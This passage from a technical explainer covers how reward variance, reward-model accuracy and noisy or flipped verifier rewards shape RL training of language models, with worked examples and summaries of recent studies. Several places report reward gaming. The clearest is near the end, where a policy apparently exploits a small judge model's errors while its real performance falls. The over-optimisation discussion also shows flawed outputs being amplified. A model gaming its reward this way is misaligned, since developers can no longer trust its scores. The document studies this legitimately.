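| B | 25% | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| C | 25% | 0.0 | 0.96 |
| D | 25% | −0.5 | 0.94 |
| Gibberish | almost 0% | −1.0 | −1.00 |

Both reward models rank all five outputs correctly, so both are 100% accurate, and both use the full range from −1 to 1. But the second uses most of that range to separate one output, which the policy never produces, from the other four, so its reward variance is 0.0005, compared with 0.3125 for the first.

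To see what this does to training, take the simplest kind of policy, which has a separate adjustable number (a logit) for each output and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. Policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to:

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

For output A, this is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19 under the first reward and 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075 under the second. After one step of size 1, the probability of A rises from 25% to 29.9% under the first reward, but only to 25.2% under the second. Every gap between the probable outputs is 25 times smaller under the second reward, so the policy takes 25 times as long to make the same progress.

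The general result follows from squaring these changes and adding them up. Because a probability is never more than 1, π(y)² is never more than π(y), and so:

Σ π(y)² (r(y) − average)² ≤ Σ π(y) (r(y) − average)² = reward variance

The length of the gradient therefore cannot exceed the standard deviation of the reward. When the reward is nearly the same for all the outputs the policy tends to write, the gradient is close to zero. The KL penalty doesn't change this at the start of training, because its gradient is zero while the policy is identical to the reference policy.

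A small gradient at the start would not matter much if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues show that it can't, because low reward variance makes the higher derivatives of the objective small too, so the landscape stays flat for some distance around the starting point. Their first theorem says that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least:

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

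The average is over the training prompts, and the bound applies to both the ground-truth reward and the proxy. If the variance falls a thousandfold, the minimum time rises tenfold, though the real slowdown can be greater. In the example, the variance falls by a factor of 625, which raises the minimum time 8.5 times, but training takes 25 times as long.

The second theorem compares two extreme reward models. The first ranks every output correctly, but the scores it gives to probable outputs can be arbitrarily close together, so training can take arbitrarily long. The second gives one good output a high score and ranks all the others in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible outputs, it correctly ranks only the pairs containing that output, which are 0.2% of all pairs. Training with it can still raise the ground-truth reward quickly, in time inversely proportional to that output's starting probability.

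Nobody would build the second reward model, since it requires knowing a good output in advance. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, but the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful.

These proofs all assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas in real training developers estimate the gradient from a few samples. The time bound holds for general language models, but its constant depends on output length, the KL penalty and the network. The second theorem and a third, about differences between policies, hold only for a policy with a separate logit for each output. A real network shares its weights among outputs, so raising the probability of one good answer also raises that of similar answers.

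### A test with a flattened reward model

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small openly available language model. They used ArmoRM as the ground truth and trained five reward models on different proportions of on-policy and off-policy preference pairs. The on-policy pairs consisted of outputs sampled from the starting policy, and the off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset of other models' outputs. One reward model was trained only on on-policy pairs, one only on off-policy pairs, and three on both.

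The sixth reward model was an artificially altered version of the ground-truth reward. The team reduced the gaps between its scores but kept their order, so the reward was perfectly accurate but flat. All rewards were put on a common scale before their variance was measured.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
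| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The team trained the policy with each reward for six passes over the data, using RLOO, and repeated every run three times. The flattened reward raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than most of the less accurate models did. For about the first two passes, training on a learned proxy also raised the ground-truth reward more than training on the unaltered ground truth, which has a lower variance than any of the five trained models.

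After one pass, the gain in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

These figures are weaker evidence against accuracy than they appear, because the flattened model influences them so much. Among the five ordinary reward models, on-policy accuracy and reward variance both fall from the first row to the fifth, so without the flattened model the experiment can't show which of the two matters. The published rank correlations also imply that, after one pass, the flattened model was already ahead of the one trained only on off-policy pairs. The experiment confirms that a flat reward slows training even when its ranking is perfect, but it doesn't show how often the reward models developers use are flat enough for this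 to matter.

A second experiment used four public reward models, whose scores on the original *RewardBench* ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The least accurate, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy tested and, as the theory predicts, produced the largest gain in proxy reward. Ground-truth reward did not rise correspondingly, because the model was often wrong. The best reward model differed from policy to policy and was not always the most accurate one.

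Accuracy also matters more the longer training lasts. In runs that used a learned proxy, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner than in runs trained on it directly, and sometimes then fell. With more accurate reward models, the policy typically reached a given ground-truth reward while changing less, as measured by KL divergence.

### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

In the Pythia experiment, the reward model with the highest off-policy accuracy of the five had the lowest on-policy accuracy, and training with it produced the worst policy of all six after one pass. Outputs from a single policy are harder to tell apart than the mixed outputs in most benchmarks, as the comparison with Chatbot Arena showed, and they may contain mistakes absent from the reward model's training data.

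Malik and colleagues found large effects of this kind. Their starting policy was Tulu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on example answers. Reward models built on Tulu worked well, but policies trained with reward models built on Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 scored much lower, even though both versions come from the same base model. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark barely improved the policy, and changing the weight of the KL penalty didn't close the gap. The researchers therefore advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train their own, instead of downloading the finished model.

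The reward model and the policy don't always need a common origin. Wang and colleagues successfully trained policies based on Qwen3 with a reward model based on the older Qwen2.5, and they report that large reward models handle unfamiliar outputs better. But they used only prompts from the reward model's training data, because prompts unlike those often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They also left out mathematics, after an early run that included it lowered results on a mathematics competition by 2%.

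Even a reward model that is accurate on the starting policy's outputs may not remain so, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse this using the exact solution of the objective with a KL penalty. If training fully succeeds, each output's new probability is proportional to:

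π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose a reward model scores all ordinary answers 0 and one kind of flawed answer 2, though the flawed kind deserves no higher score. If flawed answers make up 1% of the starting policy's outputs, only about 2% of random pairs contain one flawed and one ordinary answer, so the mistake can lower pairwise accuracy by at most two points. With β at 0.5, the flawed answers' weight grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and they make up 36% of the trained policy's outputs. Lowering β to 0.25 raises that share to 97%.

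A small average error on the starting distribution therefore guarantees little about the final policy. Higuchi and colleagues prove their detailed results for a simplified mathematical model of rewards, with a small neural network and perfect optimisation, so these results do not establish how large the effect is in practice.

### What normalising the rewards can fix

Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies the reward variance by 100 without improving the reward model, so Razin and colleagues put all their rewards on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling can correct a reward model whose scores are all too close together, but it can't help with the second reward in the example above, which already covers the full range.

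GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group, which helps. For outputs A to D, it would give exactly the same advantages under both rewards, and the policy would learn as fast from the second reward as from the first. Progress with the flattened model was slow under RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation.

The benefit disappears if the scores contain errors. Suppose each score in the example also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and therefore a variance of 0.01.

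| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from real differences | 0.3125 | 0.0005 |
| Variance from errors | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Share of total that is real | 97% | 5% |

The division gives both sets of scores a standard deviation of 1, but it leaves these shares unchanged. Under the second reward, the policy would take steps as large as under the first, but in directions that are 95% error. Without the division, those steps would be about a fifth as large. The division also gives prompts whose answers are about equally good as much weight as prompts whose answers clearly differ in quality.

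This fits what Wang and colleagues saw when they trained with GRPO. Their smaller reward models gave noisier scores, and training stayed stable only with extra measures, such as a KL penalty and further reshaping of the rewards. Training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model needed neither.

Normalising rewards can also shrink useful differences between answers. To stop the policy from mixing languages, the same team checked answers to English prompts for words from other languages. If an answer contained any, they set its reward 10 points below the lowest in the batch. In a group of eight answers with one such penalty, the standard deviation of the rewards is at least 3.3, so normalising reduces a gap of 0.5 between two unpenalised answers to 0.15 or less. The seven unpenalised answers all get roughly the same positive advantage, and the policy learns little about which of them is better.

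### Errors that slow training and errors that speed it up

Reward variance describes how fast a policy moves, but not whether it moves to the best output. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which outputs gain probability during training and classifies reward errors by their effect on the ground-truth reward. It finds that some errors that lower accuracy are harmless and some are beneficial.

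In their main example, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others −1. Suppose the policy produces the best output 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20% of the time, and each of 79 bad ones 1% of the time. The change in each logit is again the output's probability times its advantage. The table compares training on the true reward with training on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1.

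| | True reward | Proxy with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward at the start | −0.62 | −0.98 |
| Rate of change, best output's logit | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Rate of change, mediocre output's logit | 0.284 | −0.004 |
| Rate of change, best output's probability | −3.8% | +2.1% |

Under the true reward, the best output has the larger advantage (1.62 against 1.42), but the policy writes the mediocre one 20 times as often, so its logit rises much faster. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the best output becomes less likely. Eventually the policy writes the mediocre output almost every time, which brings the average reward close to 0.8 and shrinks the best output's advantage to about 0.2. Progress nearly stops because this advantage is small and the policy hardly ever writes the best output. Under the proxy, only the best output scores above average, so the policy moves towards it from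 the start.

Shang and colleagues ran simulations with these three reward values and saw the same pattern. The policy stayed stuck on the mediocre output for longer when the best output was rarer at the start. They also proved that the delay grows without limit as the best output's starting probability, p, approaches zero. The policy needs time of at least order p^(−14/13) to reach the best output with the true reward, and at most order 1/p with the proxy. The ratio of these bounds grows very slowly as p shrinks, so the theorem guarantees a large relative delay only when the best output is extremely rare, although the actual delay may be larger than the bound.

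The example also shows that reward variance does not fully explain how quickly a policy trains. At the start, the variance is 0.54 under the true reward and 0.04 under the proxy, yet the policy reaches the best output sooner with the proxy. The higher variance does produce faster improvement at first, but towards the mediocre output. A developer who stops training early might therefore prefer the true reward, since a policy that reliably earns 0.8 is better than one that still mostly produces bad answers.

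The same analysis gives the following classification:

| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can settle on the bad output |
| A bad but common output scores above the policy's average and below the best output | Harmful: the policy can get stuck there for a long time |
| An output has the wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Benign, unless it is the best output |
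| An output that the policy almost never writes has the wrong score | Benign |
| A mediocre but common output has a low score | Can be beneficial |

The case in the first row leads to over-optimisation, the familiar danger. The danger in the second row is less obvious, because the best output still has the highest score and the policy would eventually reach it with more training.

The fourth row holds only for a limited training time. The error is proven harmless only if the output's starting probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially as training continues. An output too rare to matter in a short run may therefore matter in a long one, as the flawed answers in the earlier example did.

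The theory covers a single prompt and a simple policy in which each output has fixed features, again with exact gradients. The result about mediocre outputs also assumes that outputs share no features. When the best and the mediocre output have similar features, learning the mediocre one can help the policy learn the best one, and the delay may disappear. The policy may never reach the best output if their features point in opposite directions. Real answers often share features. For example, a correct proof and a nearly correct one have most of their steps in common, so learning to write the nearly correct proof may bring a model closer to writing the correct one.

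### Counting only the errors that matter

If some errors are harmless, a measure of reward model quality should ignore them. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which changes one condition. Ordinary accuracy counts an example as correct if every rejected output scores below the preferred one. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct if every rejected output scores below the policy's average:

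highest rejected score < max(preferred score, policy's average score)

Suppose a reward model scores the preferred output 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4, while the policy's outputs average 0.9. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training wouldn't push a policy that averages 0.9 towards an output that scores 0.4. Harm-aware accuracy depends on the policy's average score, which the developer has to find by sampling, so the same reward model can have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy.

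The team trained each of four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families three times with each of 13 reward models. ArmoRM again supplied the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in ground-truth reward than ordinary accuracy. Choosing reward models by harm-aware accuracy also tended to give lower regret, which is the percentage of the best available gain that a developer loses by choosing the reward model with the highest score. If the best reward model would raise the ground-truth reward by 0.5 and the chosen one raises it by 0.4, the regret is 20%.

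But every correlation stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. The patterns were similar with another set of prompts, another ground-truth model and a GPT model as judge. Giving less weight to outputs that the policy rarely writes did not consistently help, so errors on rare outputs are probably not the main reason ordinary accuracy predicts so poorly.

The new measure can fail when the policy is much better than the models that wrote the test outputs. Nearly all of those outputs may then score below the policy's average, in which case almost any ranking of them counts as correct. The measure also does not reflect how far apart the scores are.

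### Partial credit for partly correct answers

The same problem can arise with verifiable rewards. When an answer has to pass several checks, a developer can reward each check passed or reward only answers that pass all of them. Partial credit gives the policy something to learn from when full success is rare, but the policy can get stuck on partly correct answers, which earn a middling reward.

Suppose that each answer has to meet two constraints, one easy and one hard. In a group of eight answers, one meets both, four meet only the easy one, and three meet neither. GRPO gives these advantages:

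| Answers | Partial credit: reward | Partial credit: advantage | All or nothing: reward | All or nothing: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One meets both | 1 | 1.89 | 1 | 2.65 |
| Four meet the easy one | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Three meet neither | 0 | −1.13 | 0 | −0.38 |

Partial credit makes the four half-right answers more probable, while the all-or-nothing reward makes them less probable and raises the probability of the fully correct answer by more. But if no answer in the group meets both constraints, every answer gets an all-or-nothing reward of zero, and the policy learns nothing from that group.

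Shang and colleagues tested both rewards on Qwen3-1.7B. For each dataset, they chose two checkable instructions, such as starting the response with a verb, and added both to ordinary prompts. When the policy already followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the policy initially followed the two at similar rates, both rewards tended to work well.

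In some of the team's other runs, the policy at first met one constraint far more often than the other, yet it still learned both quickly with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. Measuring these starting rates before training takes little compute, but they are only a rough guide to which reward will work.

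## Random errors in the reward

Automatic checks make mistakes too. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the stored answer is 1/3. This is a false negative, a correct answer that gets no reward. A false positive is a wrong answer that gets rewarded, such as a program that passes its unit tests but fails on an input they don't cover. The harm depends on how common these errors are and whether they average out.

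### Why independent errors average out

Suppose each output gets its true reward r plus an error η, which has a mean of zero and doesn't depend on the output. The average policy-gradient update is then:

E[(r + η) ∇ log π(y|x)] = E[r ∇ log π(y|x)] + E[η] · E[∇ log π(y|x)]

Since E[η] is zero, the last term disappears and the average update is the same as with a clean reward. For example, a correct answer whose true reward is 1 might score 1.3 once and 0.7 another time, which together have the same effect as two scores of 1.

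Individual updates do become noisier. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a limit on the extra variance for REINFORCE, the basic form of policy gradient. With one reward per output, it is at most:

σ²W² / K

Here σ² is the variance of the error, W² is the mean squared length of the gradient term ∇ log π, and K is the number of sampled outputs. Doubling K halves this limit, so these errors increase the compute needed but don't change what the policy learns on average.

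### Flipped rewards

A checker that returns only 0 or 1 can't make zero-mean errors, because a mistake on a correct answer always lowers its reward and a mistake on a wrong answer always raises it. Suppose each reward flips with probability p. An output with true reward r then has an expected reward of:

(1 − p)r + p(1 − r) = p + (1 − 2p)r

The added term p is the same for every output, so subtracting a baseline removes it and leaves the true reward multiplied by 1 − 2p. At p = 0.5 that factor is zero, and the policy learns nothing about correctness. Above 0.5 it is negative, and training favours wrong answers.

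If each 0/1 reward is flipped with probability p = 0.2 and the policy is right half the time, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so the gap between them falls from 1 to 0.6. Half of all rewards are still 1, so their spread is unchanged and the update is roughly as noisy as before. Averaging n samples reduces noise by a factor of √n, so restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many samples.

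| Rewards flipped | Signal left | Samples needed at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

When the two error rates differ, the factor 1 − 2p becomes J = 1 − (false negative rate) − (false positive rate), which statisticians call Youden's index. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python code with various amounts of error added to the reward. Accuracy rose during training when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the formula predicts.

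### When correct answers are rare

Even a checker with a high J can reward mostly wrong outputs if the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose the false positive and false negative rates are 5% each, so J is 0.9, and the policy solves a problem only 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are correct, and the checker rewards 95 of them. It also rewards 495 of the 9,900 wrong outputs, so only 95 of the 590 rewarded outputs, or 16%, are correct.

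| True success rate | Share of rewarded outputs that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

False positives cause almost all of this damage. At a 1% success rate, eliminating false negatives would raise the share of correct outputs only from 16% to 17%, while cutting false positives to 0.5% would raise it to 66%.

The average update still favours correct answers, because a correct answer has a 95% chance of a reward and a wrong one only 5%. But the variance of the rewards rises from 0.0099 to 0.0555, nearly all of it due to the checker's errors, and by the same calculation as before, the policy needs about seven times as many samples as with a clean reward. At a 50% success rate, the same checker would increase the number of samples needed by only about a quarter.

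Individual groups can be misleading. If GRPO draws eight answers per group, 92% of groups contain no correct answer, and the policy would learn nothing from them with a clean reward. With a 5% false-positive rate, a third of those groups contain at least one rewarded wrong answer. If there is exactly one, its advantage is 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

### Errors that repeat and errors that a group shares

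The averaging argument applies to errors that occur independently each time the checker scores an output. A wrong answer stored with a problem causes the same mistake on every pass over the data. If rewards are reversed for a random 20% of problems on each pass, a typical problem gets the right rewards on eight passes out of ten. If instead 20% of problems have wrong stored answers, those problems get the wrong rewards on all ten. This distinction matters much less with a single pass.

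A wrong stored answer also has little effect unless the policy produces it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls such a label active if the policy sometimes gives that answer and inactive if it never does. Suppose the true answer is 15 and the stored answer is 12. If none of eight samples ends in 12, they all score 0 and the problem adds no training signal. If three end in 12, GRPO gives those three an advantage of 1.29 and the other five −0.77, including any that correctly end in 15.

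Learned reward models are closer to the stored-answer case because they normally give the same output the same score every time, so scoring it again doesn't reveal an error. Labelers disagree often, and training on many labels averages out some of their random mistakes, but the rest become fixed errors in the model. These errors can still cancel across different outputs if they aren't tied to a feature that the policy can learn to produce.

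Errors can also be common to all the answers in a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared four patterns of error on short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, and each pattern flipped test results at a rate of 10%. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on held-out problems, scored without errors:

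| What flips together | Best reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| One test, for every answer in the group | 0.893 | 0.881 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| Each test result separately | 0.854 | 0.852 |

Errors that the whole group shared did less harm than errors that differed between answers. The last three rows come from only two training runs each. The pattern was the same with a second model, though that result comes from even fewer runs.

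A likely explanation is that the two kinds of error affect groups of equally good answers differently. If all eight answers are correct, reversing every reward leaves the rewards equal, so all advantages stay at zero. If each reward instead flips independently with a probability of 10%, at least one flips in 57% of such groups. When exactly one flips, the correct answer marked wrong gets an advantage of −2.65. Groups in which every answer is correct become more common as the policy improves.

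### What normalisation and clipping change

When the whole group flips, every advantage changes sign. The average advantage is therefore exactly 1 − 2p times the clean one, even after GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Separate flips also change the standard deviation, so the effect is less simple. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of correct answers then exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Relative to a clean reward, the policy learns at a speed of:

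J × (standard deviation of clean rewards) / (standard deviation of noisy rewards)

With 20% of rewards flipped, the expected normalised update is 60% as large as with clean rewards when the success rate is 50%, 41% when it is 90%, and 15% when it is 99%. As the success rate nears 100%, clean rewards become almost identical, and dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies the few differences left. False negatives keep the standard deviation large, which removes this amplification. In the long run, cutting the remaining error a hundredfold multiplies the total training time by ten with clean rewards and by a hundred with false negatives.

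The same analysis predicts that noise affects the speed of learning but not the final accuracy, as long as J is positive. However, the analysis treats each prompt separately and assumes the policy already produces some correct answers. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction with two small Qwen models on school mathematics. The accuracy gap between clean and noisy rewards persisted even with many more samples per prompt. More samples make each update less noisy but don't add updates, so slower learning could still explain part of the gap.

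PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit how far an output's probability can move in one round of updates. Clipping has almost no effect on this analysis when steps are small, but with larger steps it can stop errors from cancelling. Suppose a correct answer is already 1.3 times as probable as when the policy sampled it, and the limit is 1.2. A correct reward would no longer raise the answer's probability, but a reversed reward would still lower it, because the limit on increases doesn't restrict decreases. If 20% of groups have reversed rewards, the average update lowers that answer's probability.

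### The dispute over tolerance to noise

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that a model can still learn when 40% of rewards are flipped, which leaves a fifth of the signal. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards of all four sampled answers for 40% of the questions. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. Training collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 50% of the questions.

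But much of that rise didn't require knowing which answers were correct. When the same team rewarded stock phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking the answers, accuracy peaked at 70.2% before declining. Rewarding answers that were accurately checked raised accuracy 5.6 points above that peak, and flipping 40% of those rewards removed 3.8 of the 5.6 points. By this measure, the policy was much less tolerant of noise than the rise from 5% to 72% suggests.

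Flipping each answer's reward independently lowered test scores in another mathematics experiment. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, used a flip probability of 25% while training Qwen3-4B-Base. GRPO averaged 32.2 over four tests with noisy rewards and 37.4 with clean ones, up from 21.1 before training. VIMPO, a new training method that uses the reward less directly, scored 35.9 with noise and 39.5 without. These gaps probably overstate the harm, because the noisy runs stopped after 200 steps while the clean ones continued. Each setting also had only one run.

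Plesner and colleagues reported much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 Python problems, reversing the rewards of whole groups and redrawing the errors each time a problem came up. The reward, averaged over two late evaluations, stayed within one percentage point of the clean result (0.890) with up to 20% noise and within about two points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40%. There were only 90 test problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better. A penalty for answers without a code block was always applied correctly, so part of the training signal stayed clean.

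The strongest challenge to the evidence for robustness comes from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), which attributes some of that evidence to correct labels contaminating the noisy data. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) had reported that training on labels that were supposedly all wrong came within 5% of clean training on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of those labels and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

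A recheck of the whole dataset with GPT-5 models, with samples verified by hand, removed 16.4% of it. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong answers, led to 9.0% lower accuracy on MATH-500 than training on clean data. The policy did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer than it had before training.

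Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples and corrected 372. Across five base models, training on the original examples for ten passes gave accuracy 5.7% to 12.1% lower than training on the corrected ones.

These are the main comparisons:

| What the experiment corrupted | Do errors repeat? | Loss relative to clean training |
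|---|---|---|
| All rewards for 40% of mathematics questions | No, less than one pass | 3.8 points (peak scores) |
| 25% of mathematics rewards, separately (GRPO) | No, less than one pass | 5.2 points |
| All rewards for 20% of Python groups | No, redrawn each time | Under 1 point |
| Stored answers to 10% of mathematics problems | Yes, three passes | 1.5% |
| Stored answers to all mathematics problems | Yes, three passes | 8.5% to 10.0% |
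| Stored queries in 62% of database examples | Yes, ten passes | 5.7% to 12.1% |

At low error rates, the two sides hardly disagree. A 1.5% loss at 10% noise is small, and losses of that size are well within the uncertainty of the Python results. The title *Noisy Data is Destructive* applies mainly to much higher error rates, where fixed labels differ most from random flips. A wrong label rewards one specific mistake, whereas a completely reversed reward discourages the correct answer without favouring any particular wrong one.

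The wrong labels were mistakes the policy was already inclined to make, because the model being trained, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had generated them. Its average reward in training was 149% higher than with clean labels, so most of its updates probably reinforced existing errors. Training with random integers as labels was even worse and left accuracy below that of the untrained model. The policy would rarely match a random label, but if one answer in a group of 16 does so by luck, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 3.87.

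However, wrong labels that stay fixed during training don't always do so much harm. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer, in training sets of 2,048 problems. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most results stayed close to those from clean labels, and Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. This is possibly because correct answers to different problems often share methods, while wrong answers have little in common, so the correct labels contribute more to performance on new problems.

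The effect of noise also depends on the base model. In that study, Llama fitted wrong labels almost as fast as correct ones, and Lv and colleagues found a Llama model less tolerant of noise than Qwen models. Results from Qwen alone may therefore make training look more robust to noise than it generally is.

Zhu and Kang object that random flips are a poor model of real checkers, which usually apply fixed rules and repeat their mistakes. Indeed, results with model-based rewards vary much more than an error rate would suggest. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, although both recognised over 90% of the passing results. The smaller judge's scores kept rising while real performance fell, which suggests that the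 policy had learned to exploit the judge's errors.

Learned reward models also showed a rough accuracy threshold. Lv and colleagues trained policies with reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate on human preference pairs. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the policy trained with the 85% model had a net advantage of 4 percentage points over the one trained with the 75% model, and 25 points over the one trained with the 65% model. The 65% model's scores also had about a third of the variance of the 85% model's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of lower variance.

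### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a checker errs, a simple formula removes the bias from its rewards:

corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

What Cai and colleagues call a backward correction adjusts the observed rewards so that their averages match the true rewards. If 20% of rewards are flipped, an observed 1 becomes 1.33 and an observed 0 becomes −0.33. A correct answer then averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.

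The correction restores the size of the signal but enlarges the noise by the same factor, so the policy needs as many samples as before. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, the correction has no effect in GRPO, because normalisation cancels the shift and the rescaling, and in RLOO it is equivalent to a higher learning rate. It is more useful when error rates differ between prompts, because uncorrected training gives more weight to prompts where the checker makes fewer errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the error rates first when they are unknown.

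The average error rate doesn't show which stored answers are wrong. Zhu and Kang tested forward correction, a related method from Cai and colleagues, and gave it the true error rate. With half the labels wrong, neither it nor four other variants of GRPO, including ones with modified clipping, consistently improved on plain GRPO. All five performed 3.1% to 7.3% worse than training on clean labels.

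Another approach repairs the labels during training. The method in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* replaces a doubtful label with the policy's majority answer, but only if that answer is becoming more common and has stayed consistent over earlier updates. With 10% to 90% of labels wrong, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.6% to 3.9% on benchmarks similar to the training data. It has the same weakness as majority vote, since a common mistake could pass both tests and become the new label.

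### Many cheap labels or fewer careful ones

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many unreliable labels or fewer reliable ones. Timor and colleagues reduce the choice to one quantity. If a label costs c and its error has variance σ²(c), the budget B pays for B/c labels, and the limit on the extra variance is proportional to:

c × σ²(c)

The best label is the one with the smallest product of price and error variance. Careful labels at twice the price are therefore better only if they cut the variance by more than half. Averaging the judgements of several independent labelers leaves the product unchanged, because three labelers cost three times as much and reduce the variance to a third. If some of the variance remains at any price and the rest is inversely proportional to price, the cheapest labels are best.

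This calculation counts only the variance from label errors. Extra labels also let the policy learn from more outputs, which favours cheap labels. After correction, a careless label that is wrong 20% of the time has an error variance of 0.44, and a careful one that is wrong 5% of the time has 0.059, so by the formula the careful label is worth up to 7.6 times the price. But at a 50% success rate, training needs 2.8 times as many samples with careless labels as with a clean reward, and 1.2 times as many with careful ones, so the careful label is worth only about 2.25 times as much. At a 1% success rate, where false positives far outnumber correct answers, it is worth 6.6 times as much. Including the cost of generating each output would raise these figures further.

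All of this assumes that the errors are independent. Timor and colleagues also prove that a bias in the reward adds an error to the gradient that doesn't shrink as the number of samples grows, so extra labels that share the same mistake add no information.

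## Why random rewards can appear to work

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards decided by coin toss raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Coin-toss rewards contain no information about correctness, like those from a checker that flips half of all rewards, so training on them should achieve nothing. Several teams have since tried to explain the gain, and they still disagree.

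### Five rewards, one model

Shao and colleagues trained the model using GRPO for 300 steps, with 16 answers per problem and no KL penalty. The model started at 49.4%. The runs differed only in which answers earned a reward of 1.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
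| Incorrect label | A wrong answer that the untrained model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | Heads in a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any final answer in a box | 13.8 |

(Some of the incorrect labels were actually correct, as Zhu and Kang found.)

Random rewards eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, whether the probability of reward was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001. At 0.001, only 1.6% of groups contain any reward, and the rest have no effect on the policy. With a probability of zero, nothing changed.

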